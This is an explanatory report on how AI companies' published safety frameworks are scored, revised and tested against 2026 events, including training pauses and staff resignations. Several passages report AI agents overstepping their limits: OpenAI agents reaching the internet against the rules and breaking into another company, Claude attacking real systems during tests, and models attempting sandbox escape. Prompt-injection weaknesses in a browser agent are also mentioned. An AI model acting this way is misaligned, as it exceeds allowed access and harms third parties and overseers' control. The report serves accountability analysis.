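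The frameworks are weakest in areas that matter for agents. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Developers already measure and publish rates of this kind, so they could commit to a maximum.

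The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks, and averaged their grades. The experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

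The table compares the five companies that appear in both studies, with grades from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, AI Safety Index | Overall grade, AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

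The other four companies in the index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, received framework grades of D- or F. The institute advises all four to publish a full framework.

Both studies rank Anthropic and OpenAI first and find similar gaps. According to the institute, the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Its lowest grades were for existential safety, which covers how companies prepare for AI that could escape human control. The best grade in that category was D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

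METR's comparison of common elements shows what companies have promised but gives no scores, so readers have to judge for themselves whether the promises are adequate.

### Objections to the scores

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether a commitment exists, not whether it is a good one, so a company can raise its score by writing more. A company could score well for setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it, while a company with excellent internal practices could score badly because it keeps them private.

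They reply that companies should publish these practices, since outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they haven't seen. This is a good defence of the score as a measure of accountability, but not as a measure of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly notes that the index's grades don't certify how safely a model performs in production.

Companies can also make promises more easily when they are unlikely to have to act on them. Companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

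The weights are also a matter of judgement. Anthropic leads by one point largely because it scored 49% on governance, compared with OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted half as much, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%, so the order of the top two means little. The finding that scores are low is firmer. No company scored above 50% under any of the four headings, so no reweighting could raise a company's overall score above 50%. Stelling and colleagues also published their reasoning for all 780 scores, which lets readers apply their own weights, while the institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

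Some critics question the institute's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and several panel members share its concerns. Stelling and colleagues used a published scoring scale and produced a similar ranking, which suggests that the panel's views don't explain the order at the top, though those views may have made the grades harsher overall.

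Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, and that users of these models can build in the controls they need. A careful business customer can do so, but a malicious user can remove controls just as easily. Developers of open models can also still publish a framework.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions. Version 2.2 earned credit for promising to pause training, but Anthropic has since dropped that promise, so the 34% score may no longer describe the company's policy.

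### What outsiders can check

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Twenty companies have now signed the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The list is undated, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish one.

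Another checkable promise is to release test results with each model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports such results. Stelling and colleagues say this broke a commitment in xAI's framework. Grok 4's hacking ability also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

For most other promises, the main evidence comes from the company. System cards report how a model performed before release, and Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. Outsiders can use these documents to compare a company's reported results with its stated thresholds, but the company chooses which tests to run and what to leave out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of the August 2026 Risk Report.

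Testing by outsiders helps only if they can report what they find. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. Seven didn't mention internal audits of their risk management. Anthropic committed to a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked.

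Incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 showed how much public documents can leave out. The index's experts considered evidence up to 3 June and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. By then, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet against the rules, and Claude had attacked real systems during tests. The experts couldn't have known about either, because OpenAI first disclosed its problem in July and Anthropic hadn't yet found its own.

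People working inside a company have a better chance of noticing such problems. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require them at every frontier developer, along with testing by government agencies or organisations that they license. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the proposal. Under it, the evaluators would judge whether a company's controls are adequate and verify that they operate as described. Compliance checks now lack that verification. Until a law exists, a company can decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement.

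### What agent developers disclose

Many companies that sell agents don't develop the underlying model, so a model developer's framework covers only part of the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Sellers often added their own tools, instructions and permissions, which can change how safely an agent behaves.

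The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, including its guardrails, sandboxing and test results. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer refers to a safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation documented | 9 |
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
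| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party documented | 3 |

Half the agents came from developers that referred to a framework, but only five had published internal safety results. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works with very little supervision once a user gives it a task, and security researchers had reported several prompt-injection weaknesses in it. Staufer and colleagues found research by Perplexity on resisting injection, but no safety tests of Comet and no third-party testing. HubSpot, which sells agents for business work, named the company that had tested its product's security but gave no methods or results.

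An empty entry in the index means only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. They did not test the agents, and a developer may have run good tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some developers may have disclosed more since then, but the index shows that a customer choosing an agent in early 2026 usually had no published evidence about the safety of the whole product.

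### When a company changes its promise

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by rewriting it first. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, accuses companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

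When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which lets readers judge it, but found that other companies explained their changes less. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety cases "will be updated" after further testing, then changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. Either company may have kept its internal practice the same, but if it did not, outsiders could no longer show that it had broken a commitment.

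Even an unchanged promise can be hard to apply. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused some training but continued other work, and it restarted its largest planned run four days before confirming the Critical rating. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the duty to halt began and which work counted as "further development", and OpenAI decides both because it interprets its own framework.

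Courts may eventually have to decide such questions, since California's law penalises developers that violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A violation would be harder to prove if the commitment were vague.

### Did a framework cause the 2026 pauses?

If frameworks reduce risk, they should sometimes make a company stop when it would otherwise have continued. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that after the summer's incidents OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan links both pauses to the incidents and mentions no framework threshold.

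OpenAI's framework may have played some part in the pause, because the company was also deciding whether Astra was Critical. But the Hugging Face breach seems to have come first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, reports chief executive Sam Altman saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's announcement about Astra came a week later. The framework's effect is clearer afterwards, when OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards were sufficient before releasing the model.

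Anthropic's framework is a less likely cause, since it has no threshold for hacking and no longer contains a firm promise to pause alone. Staff pressure is another possible explanation. Some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development. The statement, signed by at least 1,386 people, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. If they are right, voluntary thresholds constrain companies least when competition is closest.

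Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he considers them ad hoc and wants slowdowns that are "predictable" and "verifiable". Thresholds are supposed to make slowdowns predictable, but in both cases outsiders learned of the decision from the company and could not have predicted when the company would pause or for how long.

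The two highest-scoring developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the best-known failures, but this does not show that frameworks make companies less safe. Both companies also have some of the most capable models, and both published long accounts of what went wrong. A company with weaker models might have fewer serious incidents, and one that searched less carefully might report none.

### The November training delay

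Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an incident, put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company then had. Amodei called the delay proactive and attributed it to this new standard, without citing a threshold in the company's framework.

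The delay shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up time for safety. Amodei describes six weeks as substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

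The forecast postponement is two to three days, about 5–7% of the 42-day delay, because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its other research. Researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use them when training begins.

The forecast doesn't measure how much safer the delay makes Anthropic's next model. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and either could be worthwhile even if the delay doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive. Evidence of a benefit would be a measurable improvement by January, such as fewer attempts by the model to escape a sandbox or stronger defenses when outsiders try to steal the weights.

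Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland forecasts that applying this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate does not independently confirm Lifland's. Both forecasts suggest that a short wait applied to every model would slow progress more than a single six-week delay. Even so, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days badly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

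These arguments stem from a disagreement about what careful companies can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. Lifland's group believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On that view, a company could follow its framework perfectly and still leave most of the long-term risk in place.

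### Two resignations

Two departures that autumn drew attention to the views of staff, who can see things that no published document reveals. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply carries particular weight because he was still responsible for the work.

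David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company. Those reports are among the main public evidence of how OpenAI applies its framework. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes his essay in *The Atlantic*, in which he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that leading AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant. If he is right, OpenAI could improve its framework's text and score higher in assessments without becoming much safer.

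Robinson also criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay's claim that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. This is one former employee's account, not an audit, but it fits the summer's events. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all tests of its most capable agents only after some of them had broken into another company. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which doesn't answer Robinson's objection that the strengthening comes after the failures.
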